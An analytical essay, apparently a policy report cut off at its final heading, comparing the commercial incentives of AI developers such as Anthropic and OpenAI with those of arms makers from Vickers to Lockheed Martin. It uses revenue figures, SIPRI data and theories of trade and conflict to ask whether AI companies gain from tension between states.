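# How AI developers' incentives differ from those of arms makers, and what this means for conflict between states

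## The charge against arms makers and the argument that AI developers differ

Critics have long accused private arms makers of stirring up arms races, and even wars, because rivalry between states increases weapons sales to governments. The accusation peaked in the 1930s, when arms makers were called "merchants of death", and critics still make it. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) calls for a new inquiry into the five largest American weapons contractors: Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX.

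None of those five is a leading builder of the artificial intelligence (AI) models over which the United States and China now compete. The leading builders, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell to offices, programmers and the general public. Yet people in the AI industry also warn of a dangerous foreign rival. Whether the old accusation applies to these companies depends on their incentives, specifically who pays them and whether they gain or lose when relations between states worsen.

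### The merchants-of-death thesis

The merchants-of-death thesis is the claim that private arms makers stirred up arms races and wars for profit. It concerns the classic arms maker, a company that depends on selling weapons to governments, like Vickers in Britain before 1914 or Lockheed Martin today. On this account, rivalry between two states raises orders for weapons, which gives the companies that fill them a reason to keep the rivalry going. They spread alarm about the other side, lobby for military spending and oppose disarmament. Governments then arm faster than they otherwise would, and their neighbours respond by doing the same, which brings in more orders.

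The historian Jonathan Grant, in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, traces the charge against arms makers back to the First World War. By 1921 a League of Nations commission had listed complaints that private arms firms caused wars, used political influence to win orders, formed rings to exploit their home governments and bribed officials abroad. Interest faded in the hopeful mid-1920s and came back in 1933, when Germany walked out of the disarmament conference in Geneva. The best-known statement of the charge, *The Merchants of Death* (1934), by the academic H. C. Engelbrecht and the journalist F. C. Hanighen, gave it a name and a mass readership. In the same year the US Senate opened an investigation under Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota, which held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses.

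Together, the book and the investigation supplied evidence for each step of the charge. A passage of the book reprinted in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate* puts American munitions exports at $40 million in 1914 and $1.29 billion in 1916, and adds that munitions shares fell by 5 to 40 percent every time there was talk of peace. The findings of the Nye Committee (1936) quote a salesman for Federal Laboratories, a munitions company, as saying that in his business "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living".

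The committee also found companies spreading alarm. While a $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war-scare story. The New York Herald Tribune, which first printed the story, had already thoroughly discredited its source. The committee had no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and a long record of companies fighting such proposals. The shipbuilders' agent at the Geneva naval conference of 1927 claimed credit for its failure. Success would have cut the $53.7 million in cruiser orders that the three biggest American yards then held. Because a paid agent has reason to boast, his claim is better evidence of what the shipbuilders wanted than of what they achieved.

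A letter from Boeing's agent in China gives the clearest example of the last link, in which one state's purchase prompts its neighbour's. The agent had sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton. The agent wrote that the rival government in Nanking was angry, but that the deal was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here".

Historians mostly reject the strong claim that arms makers caused the wars. David Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, found that business lobbyists before 1914 were too weak on their own to force up military production, and that by 1913 governments were responding chiefly to the international situation. Grant, who used the unpublished archives of Vickers, Schneider-Creusot and Škoda, accepts that the critics may have been broadly right about bribery and the wish to keep factories busy, but finds their details inaccurate or missing. For example,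 the Nye Committee repeated a claim from the French parliament that the French firm Schneider had helped finance Hitler through Škoda, its Czech affiliate, which nobody has substantiated.

Stevenson's verdict has a limit, because one would not expect arms makers to have had much influence on the land arms race before 1914. That race was mainly a competition in trained soldiers, and equipment probably made up less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Most of the big private firms were more committed to warships.

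The original critics of arms makers were more careful than their reputation suggests. The Nye Committee wrote that its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely" because of munitions makers. Engelbrecht and Hanighen went further, writing that "the war system created the arms industry" and not the other way round. That leaves a weaker thesis, that arms makers sped up rivalries they had not started. This sets a low standard for comparison with AI companies. An AI company could do less harm than the arms maker Vickers and still do some, and it could even do more harm than Vickers without being the main cause of a conflict.

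### Escalation and the security dilemma

Escalation is a rise in hostility between states, from mutual restrictions through military build-up to armed conflict. It can stop before armed conflict. Stevenson describes an arms race of the late 1880s that ended in a fairly stable balance, with both sides more heavily armed than before.

States can escalate without any company urging them on. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Russia's army reform of 1910, for example, let the army move faster from peacetime to wartime strength. Its designers wanted an army that could operate in any direction, they pulled troops back from the western frontier, and their war plan at the time was cautious and defensive. But Berlin and Vienna focused on the faster mobilisation. Germany expanded its army in 1912 and 1913, France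 lengthened military service in reply, and Russia approved a still larger programme in July 1914. Crises in Morocco and the Balkans also contributed to the buildup, but Stevenson considers the 1910 reform the event most likely to have started it.

According to the merchants-of-death thesis, arms makers worsen the security dilemma because they profit from each round of arming and so have a reason to exaggerate the threat from the other side. If AI developers also worsen security dilemmas, they may do so in a different way, since most of what they sell is not weapons.

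### Four kinds of company

"AI companies" is too loose a term here because it covers businesses with different customers. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build and sell general-purpose models, which can write software or summarise a contract but can also sort intelligence reports. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that run the models. Cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out computing power in their data centres. Military AI specialists design products for armed forces and intelligence services. The usual example is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, but a purer one is White Stork, a start-up that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded in 2023 to develop attack drones for Ukraine.

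Some firms belong to several groups. Google, for example, develops models, designs its own chips and runs a cloud business. The distinction still matters because the same event can help one group and hurt another. Export controls limit the sale of specified goods, software or services abroad. When a government tightens them, a chip maker loses sales at once, while an AI developer in the same country may gain if the controls weaken a foreign competitor.

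Military AI specialists are so similar to classic arms makers that the old thesis applies to them with little change. It is harder to apply to AI developers, because their product is a dual-use technology, one that serves both civilian and military purposes. Such technologies worried governments long before computers. In 1902 British naval intelligence identified Germany's new passenger liners as a threat because their builders had designed them for rapid conversion into commerce raiders. One of the tasks of Britain's later battle cruisers was to catch them, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. Andrew Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, calls AI the "quintessential" dual-use technology because an advance in it brings advantages both in the market and on the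 battlefield.

### The argument that AI developers differ

The case for treating AI developers differently from classic arms makers rests on three premises:

1. AI developers earn mostly from civilians. Their military share, the part of revenue that comes from selling goods or services to armed forces, is small.
2. They want customers in many countries.
3. Their race rhetoric, meaning public claims that their country is in an AI race with a rival state and must not fall behind, aims mainly at avoiding regulation at home. Winning weapons orders is at most a secondary purpose.

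These are factual claims, but they first need to be stated more precisely, because classic arms makers had more in common with AI developers than the 1930s slogan suggests.

One argument that AI developers differ from arms makers is that most of their income is civilian. Bowne contrasts AI, which commercial industry mostly pays for and develops for civilian uses, with military technologies that governments funded for their own needs. But the Nye Committee found that almost no American munitions company made only military goods, and it counted du Pont, General Electric and General Motors as predominantly civilian manufacturers. Even at Krupp, the largest arms firm in the world, military goods made up only 54 percent of output in the last financial year before the First World War. Despite du Pont's civilian business, the committee repeatedly identified it as an opponent of arms control. A mostly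 civilian income is therefore not enough to set AI developers apart. Their military orders must also be small enough that they could lose them without much harm to their business. It also matters why those orders are small. Bowne's surveys and interviews showed that commercial AI firms saw the US Department of Defense as an attractive customer and that its contracting rules were among the main obstacles. A low military share can therefore result from contracting rules, which can change, as well as from reluctance to do military work.

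Europe's private arms firms also sold abroad, and Stevenson notes that they needed export orders to run their factories at full capacity. The difference must therefore be in why foreign customers buy. Peru bought submarines because it feared Chile, whereas a bank that wants an AI model to answer its customers' letters would want one without any foreign threat. The bank may also look for another supplier if relations between its government and the developer's worsen. The premise about foreign markets is therefore that AI developers sell abroad what people want in peacetime, and that tension between states puts those sales at risk.

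The premise about race rhetoric concerns motive, which is harder to establish than revenue. The Responsible Statecraft opinion piece *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* presents a strong version of the premise, that the technology industry has turned the need to race ahead into "a shield against regulation". But the same piece describes companies that lobby both to avoid regulation and to build AI into military systems, so the premise depends heavily on the word "mainly".

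Companies have also used foreign threats in the past for purposes other than selling weapons. In the years before the Washington disarmament conference of 1921–22, the American chemical industry campaigned for high tariffs on grounds of national defence. In the same period, newspaper stories gave Americans the impression that France and Britain were building huge poison-gas factories. A du Pont agent wrote some of them under an assumed name. The Nye Committee listed the campaign and the stories side by side, which suggests that the stories served the campaign. If they did, du Pont was already using fear of foreign powers to get a favourable trade law.

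### Two rival conclusions

Even if all three premises are true, they do not settle whether AI developers drive escalation more or less than arms makers do. Either conclusion needs a further assumption.

The argument that AI developers are weaker drivers of conflict than arms makers assumes that a company pushes states toward conflict only as far as it profits from conflict. Its incentive then depends on its exposure to tension, meaning how much its profit rises or falls when relations between states worsen. A classic arms maker gains from a war scare, while an AI developer with civilian customers in thirty countries stands to lose some of them. On this view, the developer has no reason to prolong a rivalry and some reason to calm it, and its talk of a race is a lobbying tactic whose effects stay within its own country.

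The opposite conclusion assumes that what a company says and sells affects a rival state regardless of the company's motive. Officials in Beijing who read that America must beat China cannot easily tell whether the line was meant for a congressional committee or is a statement of national purpose. They also see American models improve every few months and know that an army can use them. If they respond to the words and the capabilities, the company's innocent motive does not protect against conflict. The commercial motive may even make things worse. A shipyard needed a war scare only while a naval bill was before Congress, whereas a company that wants to avoid regulation can use one whenever any legislature considers a rule. And because civilian customers pay for the models, military potential can grow without a legislature ever voting to fund it. A scholar quoted in Responsible Statecraft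 similarly argues that business competition drives the security dilemma in AI and that governments do not have firm control over it.

The two assumptions are compatible. Profit could determine what a company intends, while a rival acts on what the company says and makes. AI developers would then drive escalation even though they were reluctant to.

Both conclusions also assume that companies influence governments, but the influence may run largely the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. He argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies. Engelbrecht and Hanighen had similarly described arms makers as a product of the rivalry they profited from.

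## How much each kind of company earns from the military

Published company figures support the first premise, that AI developers earn mostly from civilians. Even on generous assumptions, the contract that Anthropic signed with the US Defense Department in 2025 was worth about 1 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the premise does not fully distinguish AI developers from arms makers. Dozens of the world's largest arms producers also earn mostly from civilians, and AI developers do not usually report what armed forces pay them, so outsiders have to estimate the military share of their revenue.

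### What counts as arms revenue

The standard figures on arms makers' income come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks the hundred largest arms producers every December. SIPRI defines arms revenue as revenue from sales of military goods and services to military customers, at home or abroad. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, by Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, says this definition excludes general-purpose goods such as fuel, office equipment and uniforms, even when an army buys them. The definition is broader for services, covering information technology, maintenance, intelligence, training and logistics, but not peacetime catering or healthcare.

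SIPRI's definition works well for a missile, but a general-purpose AI model is harder to classify. SIPRI would count the model as an information technology service when an analyst uses it to sort intercepted messages, but would leave it out when an officer uses it to tidy up a memo, since that use is close to office equipment. The developer may sell the model for both uses under one contract at one price.

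The military share covers anything a company sells to armed forces, so it is wider than SIPRI's measure, which counts only military-specific goods and services. The difference hardly matters for Lockheed Martin, because products such as fighter aircraft count under both measures. It could matter much more for an AI developer, since much of what armed forces buy from it could be general-purpose software used for office work.

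SIPRI's figures also vary in quality, because there is no agreed standard for arms revenue. Sometimes SIPRI uses a company's own figure for its defence business, and sometimes the total for a defence division, which may include some civilian work. When a company reports neither, SIPRI estimates its arms revenue from contract awards and general information about its military programmes.

### The arms makers

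Lockheed Martin earned 91 percent of its revenue from arms in 2024, according to SIPRI. The share was 54 percent at RTX, which makes both missiles and airliner engines, and 46 percent at Boeing. The state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds the country's fighter aircraft, is China's largest arms producer. It earned 25 percent of its revenue from arms, although SIPRI marks that figure as a highly uncertain estimate. Its total revenue was $81.3 billion, more than Lockheed Martin's.

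The table gives the share of revenue that came from arms for 95 of the world's hundred largest arms producers. Of these, 42 earned less than half of their revenue from arms. Airbus earned 18 percent, GE Aerospace 13 percent and Mitsubishi Electric 5.1 percent. The China National Nuclear Corporation had the lowest share, 4.3 percent.

Arms revenue rose again in 2025. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for the hundred companies at $766 billion, the highest SIPRI has recorded. Lockheed Martin earned $68.3 billion of that and Boeing $34.2 billion. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports SIPRI's new figures of $46.0 billion for RTX and $21.2 billion for AVIC in *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026).

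### The AI developers

The figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, do not separate armed forces from other buyers. They divide revenue by country, by size of customer and by how customers pay. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the twelve months to September, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026).

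Other developers' military revenue is no easier to find. OpenAI, a private company, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported just over $400 billion for the same year, most of it from advertising, and Microsoft reported $281.7 billion for the year to June 2025. In 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle a cloud computing contract with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. But Google and Microsoft report revenue by line of business, so their military sales are included in much larger totals for cloud services and software.

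Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft appears in SIPRI's table of the 100 largest arms producers for 2024. Their absence is only weak evidence that their military sales are small, because SIPRI ranks only companies for which it has enough data and leaves out general-purpose goods. The company in hundredth place had arms revenue of $1.07 billion, equal to about 0.4 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so Microsoft could rank among the largest arms producers with military sales too small to notice in its accounts.

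Chinese developers are at least as hard to assess. Zhipu, a Beijing company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024. A year before the listing, the US government restricted exports to Zhipu, saying its research helped modernise China's armed forces, which the company denied. Zhipu mainly breaks down its revenue by whether customers run its models on their own machines or through the cloud, so the figures do not settle the dispute.

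In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which is on SIPRI's list, took over xAI, the leading AI developer that makes the Grok models. SIPRI estimates that SpaceX's arms revenue doubled in 2024 to $1.8 billion, but it gives no figure for the company's total revenue, so the military share can't be calculated from its data. Any estimate of what xAI's owners gain from military spending now has to include rocket launches and satellites as well as AI models.

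### What a $200 million contract amounts to

In June 2025 the US Defense Department signed an AI contract with OpenAI, and in July it signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the most that the department could spend under it. Dividing that ceiling by Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives a rough idea of its importance:

$200 million ÷ $16,300 million ≈ 1.2 percent

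The 1.2 percent figure almost certainly overstates what Anthropic earned from this contract. It is based on the contract's ceiling, which the department may not have paid in full, and the agreement covered two years. If the department had spent the full amount at an even pace, Anthropic would have received $50 million every six months, or 0.3 percent of its revenue for that half-year. Full payment became even less likely in early 2026, when the company fell out with the department over how the military could use its models.

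Anthropic can also earn military revenue by selling its models to other parts of the government, allied armed forces and companies that work for them. The calculation therefore shows that one prominent contract was small, but it does not set an upper limit on the share of the company's revenue that comes from the military.

The result also depends heavily on the date. In the first half of 2025, just before the contract, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion. The full $200 million equaled 17 percent of that. If the money were paid evenly, a half-year's payment of $50 million would have been about 4 percent, close to the China National Nuclear Corporation's military share. The contract was a significant prospect when Anthropic signed it, but it became a minor one because civilian sales grew fourteenfold within a year. OpenAI's contract was worth at most 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, and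 Google's about 0.05 percent of Alphabet's.

For an arms maker, $200 million is a small sum. Lockheed Martin earned that much from arms roughly every 26 hours in 2025.

### Palantir and Anduril

The military AI specialists depend far more on armed forces. Two of them, Anduril Industries and Palantir Technologies, first entered SIPRI's ranking in 2025, with the fastest growth in arms revenue of any company on the list. Arms revenue grew by 115 percent at Anduril, which makes drones, uncrewed submarines and the software that controls them, and by 67 percent at Palantir. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues put Anduril's arms revenue at $2.0 billion and Palantir's at $1.4 billion. Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026) gives a slightly lower $1.89 billion for Anduril.

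Anduril is a private company and does not publish full accounts, but the military share of its revenue is probably close to 100 percent because it designs nearly all its products for armed forces and border agencies. Palantir earned about 31 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion from the military. The rest came from businesses and civilian government bodies such as health services.

Palantir earns a surprisingly small share of its revenue from the military for a military AI specialist, well below Boeing's 46 percent in 2024 and only a little above AVIC's 25 percent. This share is a poor measure of how close its products are to the fighting. ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Defense Department project involving Palantir, to identify targets during strikes on Iran that began in February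 2026.

The specialists' contracts are also much larger than those of the general-purpose developers. In 2025 Palantir received a $795 million increase to one existing contract for US Army software, almost as much as the combined ceilings of the four AI developers' contracts. In the same year Anduril signed a five-year, $1.1 billion contract with the Australian Navy for autonomous undersea vehicles.

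In the table, the shares for Palantir and Anduril are estimates based on the figures above, and SIPRI's percentages use its narrower definition of arms revenue.

| Company | Period | Total revenue | Arms revenue | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | $71.0 billion | $64.7 billion | 91% |
| RTX | 2024 | $80.7 billion | $43.6 billion | 54% |
| Boeing | 2024 | $66.5 billion | $30.6 billion | 46% |
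| AVIC | 2024 | $81.3 billion | $20.3 billion (uncertain) | 25% |
| Anduril | 2025 | No full accounts | $1.9–2.0 billion | Probably near 100% |
| Palantir | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $1.4 billion | About 31% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Not reported separately | Unknown, probably low |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $13 billion | Not reported separately | Unknown, probably low |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2025 | Just over $400 billion | Not reported separately | Unknown, probably very low |
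| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $281.7 billion | Not reported separately | Unknown, probably low |
| Zhipu | 2024 | $43 million | Not reported separately | Unknown |

### The civilian business of the old arms makers

Mixed companies existed before the First World War. Krupp's military share was 54 percent then, the same as RTX's in 2024. Vickers, which built warships and guns, bought the car maker Wolseley in 1901. When military orders collapsed after the war, it moved into railway carriages and electrical equipment. Critics of the arms trade still treated Vickers as one of their main examples.

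The chemical company du Pont is the strongest evidence against the idea that a low military share settles the question. Before 1914 it sold explosives mostly to mines, quarries and builders. During the First World War it became one of the Allies' main suppliers of smokeless powder. By the early 1930s military goods had fallen to about 2 percent of its sales, a share in the same range as the estimates for Anthropic. The Nye Committee found that du Pont still opposed arms control.

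Du Pont fought over military sales that made up only 2 percent of its total, perhaps partly because it remembered how much larger that share had been in wartime. Its peacetime share was a poor guide to what it could earn if war came, because its factories and chemists could return to making powder. A company's incentives therefore depend on the military revenue it could plausibly expect, which may be far more than it earns today.

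The share of a company's revenue that comes from arms can rise or fall considerably. Rheinmetall, a German maker of tanks and ammunition, earned 78 percent of its revenue from arms in 2024. In 2025 it earned 100 percent, because it had sold its civilian businesses or converted them to arms production, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). At Diehl, another German company, the share almost tripled in a decade. The share fell at Krupp, whose successor ThyssenKrupp makes steel and submarines and earned only 6 percent of its revenue from arms in 2024.

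An AI developer could switch customers more easily than Rheinmetall, since it would not have to refit a factory. But it would be hard for military orders to overtake its civilian sales as they did at du Pont. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October 2026. To match that, armed forces would have to pay Anthropic more than they paid Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms maker, in 2025. The size of Anthropic's civilian sales sets it apart from du Pont more than its low military share does, but only as long as civilians keep buying.

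### Growth, profit margins and sales through partners

A company's managers care about where future revenue will come from, which the military's share of current revenue does not show. Armed forces supplied about a third of Palantir's revenue growth in 2025. Mitsubishi Electric earned only 5.1 percent of its revenue from arms in 2024, but that revenue had risen by 87 percent in a year, and growth that fast draws attention to a small division. Anthropic's growth has been overwhelmingly civilian. Its half-year revenue rose by about $15.1 billion between 2025 and 2026, and the whole $200 million ceiling would have accounted for 1.3 percent of the increase.

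That could change as more civilian companies enter the market. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's research on military spending and arms production, names AI as one of the trends drawing "more primarily civilian companies" into defence. A developer could also become a large military supplier while still earning most of its revenue from civilians. If it had revenue of $80 billion a year and earned 2 percent of that from the military, its military revenue would be $1.6 billion, which is more than Palantir's arms revenue in 2025 and could place it in SIPRI's Top 100. A rival state might care more about the amount of military revenue than about its share of the developer's total.

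The military share of a company's revenue can also differ from the military share of its profit. Boeing earned 46 percent of its revenue from arms in 2024, but two of its military programmes, a tanker aircraft and a trainer, together lost $3.8 billion that year. A small military business with high margins, by contrast, could be worth more to a company than its share of revenue suggests.

Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate whether military customers add to their profits, because the published figures don't include the prices those customers pay or the extra cost of running models on secure government networks. Anthropic as a whole had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, with computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion.

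Like the old arms makers, Anthropic has committed to years of spending, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment to buy. Usage-based sales supplied 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Rent on one equipment lease alone will total about $125.2 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. By contrast, the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems had $22.6 billion in orders waiting at the end of 2024, more than three years of revenue.

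If civilian demand fell, a multi-year government contract would become much more attractive to a company with fixed costs like Anthropic's. Europe's arms firms sought export orders before 1914 for a similar reason. There is no sign that Anthropic needs military money to cover its costs now, and its revenue was still rising quickly in the third quarter of 2026. But its military share is low partly because civilian demand is booming, and it may not stay low if the boom ends.

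AI developers may make some military sales through other companies. About 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. These partners rent out computing power and offer Anthropic's models alongside their own services. An army that already buys cloud computing from Amazon can use the models without signing a contract with Anthropic.

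Sales through partners could raise the military share, though probably not by enough to overturn the premise. If armed forces bought 2 percent of what Anthropic sold through partners, that would add a little under 1 percentage point to the military share of its total sales. Even if they bought 10 percent, which seems high for a product that banks, software firms and online shops use, that would add less than 5 points.

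The larger problem is that several companies can take part in one sale. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud. If an agency bought this package, SIPRI could count the payment as arms revenue for Palantir, while the portions that Palantir passed on to Anthropic and Amazon might look like ordinary commercial sales.

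## When a company gains or loses from tension between states

A company's interest in tension between states depends on how the tension changes its total profit, not just on how much of its revenue comes from armed forces. A developer that earns 1 percent of its revenue from armed forces could still profit from a crisis if its government responded by dropping a costly regulation or banning a foreign competitor. A company with large military orders could lose from the same crisis if it depended on parts from the rival state.

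### Measuring exposure to tension

To estimate a company's exposure to tension, take each of its revenue streams and multiply the stream's share of total revenue by the percentage it would rise or fall if relations worsened. Then add up the results, along with any regulation costs the company would avoid and any state aid it would gain because its government feared a rival. In symbols:

E = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ + r + a

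Each s is a revenue stream's share of total revenue, and each g is the percentage change in that stream. The avoided regulation costs, r, and the state aid, a, are percentages of the company's total revenue. If E is positive, the company gains from tension.

The table applies the formula to two invented companies, leaving out regulation and state aid for now. The shares resemble those of a large arms maker and of an AI developer with a third of its revenue abroad, but the percentage changes are made up.

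| Invented company | Revenue stream | Share of revenue | Change as tension rises | Effect on total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms maker | Military | 90% | +10% | +9.0% |
| Arms maker | Civilian | 10% | −5% | −0.5% |
| **Arms maker** | **Total** | **100%** | | **+8.5%** |
| AI developer | Military | 1% | +50% | +0.5% |
| AI developer | Foreign civilian | 33% | −10% | −3.3% |
| AI developer | Domestic civilian | 66% | 0% | 0% |
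| **AI developer** | **Total** | **100%** | | **−2.8%** |

The arms maker gains 8.5 percent and the AI developer loses 2.8 percent. The developer's military sales grow five times as fast as the arms maker's, but they start so small that they add only half a percentage point.

Avoiding regulation could turn the developer's loss into a gain. With revenue of $30 billion a year, the developer would break even once avoided regulation and state aid were worth $840 million a year. Few companies would spend that much on the paperwork for a safety law, but a law that delayed each new model by several months could cost a fast-growing developer that much in lost sales.

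The result also depends heavily on the invented changes in sales. If foreign sales fell by 1.5 percent instead of 10, the growth in military sales would cancel the loss. That could happen if most foreign customers were in allied countries, since some of those customers might buy more from the developer as they stopped using the rival state's products. Domestic sales matter more because they make up two-thirds of the developer's revenue. The example leaves them unchanged, but if the government banned the rival state's AI models, some users of those models would switch to domestic ones. A rise of a little over 4 percent in domestic sales would cancel the developer's loss.

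Profit can also change by a much larger percentage than revenue. Suppose the developer has $90 of fixed costs, such as rent on data centres, for every $100 it earns. Losing $2.80 of revenue would cut its profit from $10 to $7.20, a fall of 28 percent.

The result would be different again for a chip maker such as Nvidia, which wants to sell in China.

### Gaining from alarm and losing from conflict

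An AI developer can profit from talk of a foreign threat and still lose if the threat becomes real. While a country is only alarmed, the developer may get lighter regulation or new subsidies, and its foreign customers keep paying. If the alarm grows into a conflict, the developer could lose heavily, because it could be cut off from those customers and from advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. A munitions company, by contrast, gets orders from both alarm and war.

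The gain from alarm also comes sooner than the loss from conflict, and the company receives a larger share of the gain than of the loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's warnings about a rival save it $300 million in regulation costs this year and raise the chance of a serious conflict by one in a thousand. If the conflict would cost the company $50 billion and the rest of the world $5 trillion, the company's expected loss is $50 million, a sixth of what it saved, while everyone else's is $5 billion.

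No one can measure a change of one in a thousand in the risk of war, so a company can easily treat it as zero. If a competitor's warnings helped cause a conflict, even developers that had said nothing would lose foreign customers. Each developer therefore has little reason to withhold its own warnings, even if all of them would be worse off as a result.

Those later losses can be very large. In *Collateral Damage*, Glick and Taylor studied almost all countries with available data since 1870 and found that wars did large and lasting damage to trade, including that of neutral countries. They roughly estimate that disrupted trade may cost about as much as the direct damage of war, which includes the loss of people and their skills.

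Some developers have a particular reason to fear such losses. Anthropic, for example, would still owe billions in rent on its equipment if its foreign customers left. A company with obligations like that has to worry about a conflict even if it is three years away. But the obligations also make it more eager to avoid any regulation that would slow its sales before then.

### Which businesses want peace

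In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder used a similar imbalance between gains and losses to explain why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan expanded until they provoked coalitions strong enough to defeat them. He argued that the gains from expansion went to small groups, such as armed services and certain industries, while the public at large bore the losses. A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each lose a little. In his account, the small groups supported each other's programmes and justified them with "myths", such as the belief that a rival would back down if threatened.

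In Germany before 1914, heavy industry got a battle fleet and landowners got tariffs on imported grain. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, so Germany made more enemies than either group had wanted.

AI developers could join a bargain like this without wanting a conflict. A developer that wants light regulation, a drone maker that wants orders and an official who wants tighter export controls can all support a policy based on the same foreign threat. The combined policy may be more hostile than any of them would have chosen alone. Snyder thought this was most likely where a few organised groups dominated politics, and that democracy limited it because voters could punish leaders for the resulting harm. Stevenson found that business lobbyists were weak, which also gives reason to doubt how much industry drove German policy.

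Scholars of the "capitalist peace" expect business ties to have the opposite effect. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) summarises the version Erik Gartzke developed earlier, in which trade, open financial markets and economic development give states fewer things to fight over and let them obtain resources without conquest. In this account, they also make the costs of a war easier to foresee, which helps governments compromise.

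Under this theory, business ties can help prevent conflict even if no company lobbies for peace. When investors pull their money out of a country during a crisis, both governments can see what a fight would cost. A leader who accepts those losses also shows resolve without moving troops. But an AI developer strengthens the ties between two rivals only if it has customers, suppliers or investors in the rival state. Sales to allies give the company something to lose in a crisis, but they give the rivals no extra reason to settle.

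The evidence that trade prevents conflict is mixed, partly because countries trade less when they expect to fight. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* tries to separate cause from effect by using improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which raised trade between some countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. It finds that extra trade made conflicts between states less likely and less intense from 1962 to 2014. Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) found that between 1870 and 1938, pairs of states with extensive economic ties were more likely to have militarised disputes, and the ties had no effect on whether they went to war. The newer research identifies causes better, but Barbieri's period includes the great-power rivalries that most resemble the present one.

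Bankers are the clearest case of a business group that opposes war out of self-interest. Kirshner (2008) argues in *Appeasing Bankers* that they dread it because finance depends on economic stability, which wars and crises threaten. An AI developer that relies on outside investors to pay for data centres has some of the same reasons to worry, since a crisis can make funding scarce. But Kirshner also argues that states which appease a rival when they should stand firm are often appeasing their own bankers, so business pressure for calm could leave a state less prepared for a real threat.

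Brooks (2013), in *Economic Actors' Lobbying Influence on the Prospects for War and Peace*, argues that no economic actors in advanced states will still favour war and lobby for it. He argues that a modern war may not slow imports at all, especially for a large state or one that fights a limited war. This challenges the theory that companies unable to compete with imports benefit from war because it keeps foreign goods out.

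His argument is about war, but companies can want a tense peace without wanting war. A domestic AI developer facing a cheaper foreign competitor is in much the same position as a manufacturer struggling against imports. It could gain from a ban on the competitor's models and still have every reason to avoid a war.

Few researchers have asked executives what they think about a war. *Interest or ideology?* (Kirss, 2022) reanalysed a survey that Bruce Russett and Elizabeth Hanson of Yale University sent to 1,059 vice presidents of large American companies and financial firms in spring 1973, as US involvement in Vietnam was winding down. A little over half replied. Executives at companies that made more than a quarter of their sales outside the United States and Canada were 14.7 percentage points more likely to say that the United States had been wrong to send ground troops. Anthropic made about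 a third of its 2025 revenue abroad, so it probably passes the same threshold.

The executives' politics mattered too. Those whose view of civil liberties was one standard deviation more restrictive than the average were 10.7 points less likely to oppose the war. An AI chief executive's personal convictions could therefore matter almost as much as where the company's customers are.

Kirss warns that these results do not show that foreign sales caused the opposition. Vietnam had not been a large trading partner, so lost trade there probably doesn't explain it. He suspects the cause was wartime inflation, which made American exports less competitive. The executives were also judging a war that had already gone badly, and they might have answered differently in 1965. Still, the survey suggests that executives at companies with foreign customers can oppose a war even when their companies do little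 business in the country where it is fought.

### The objection from 1914

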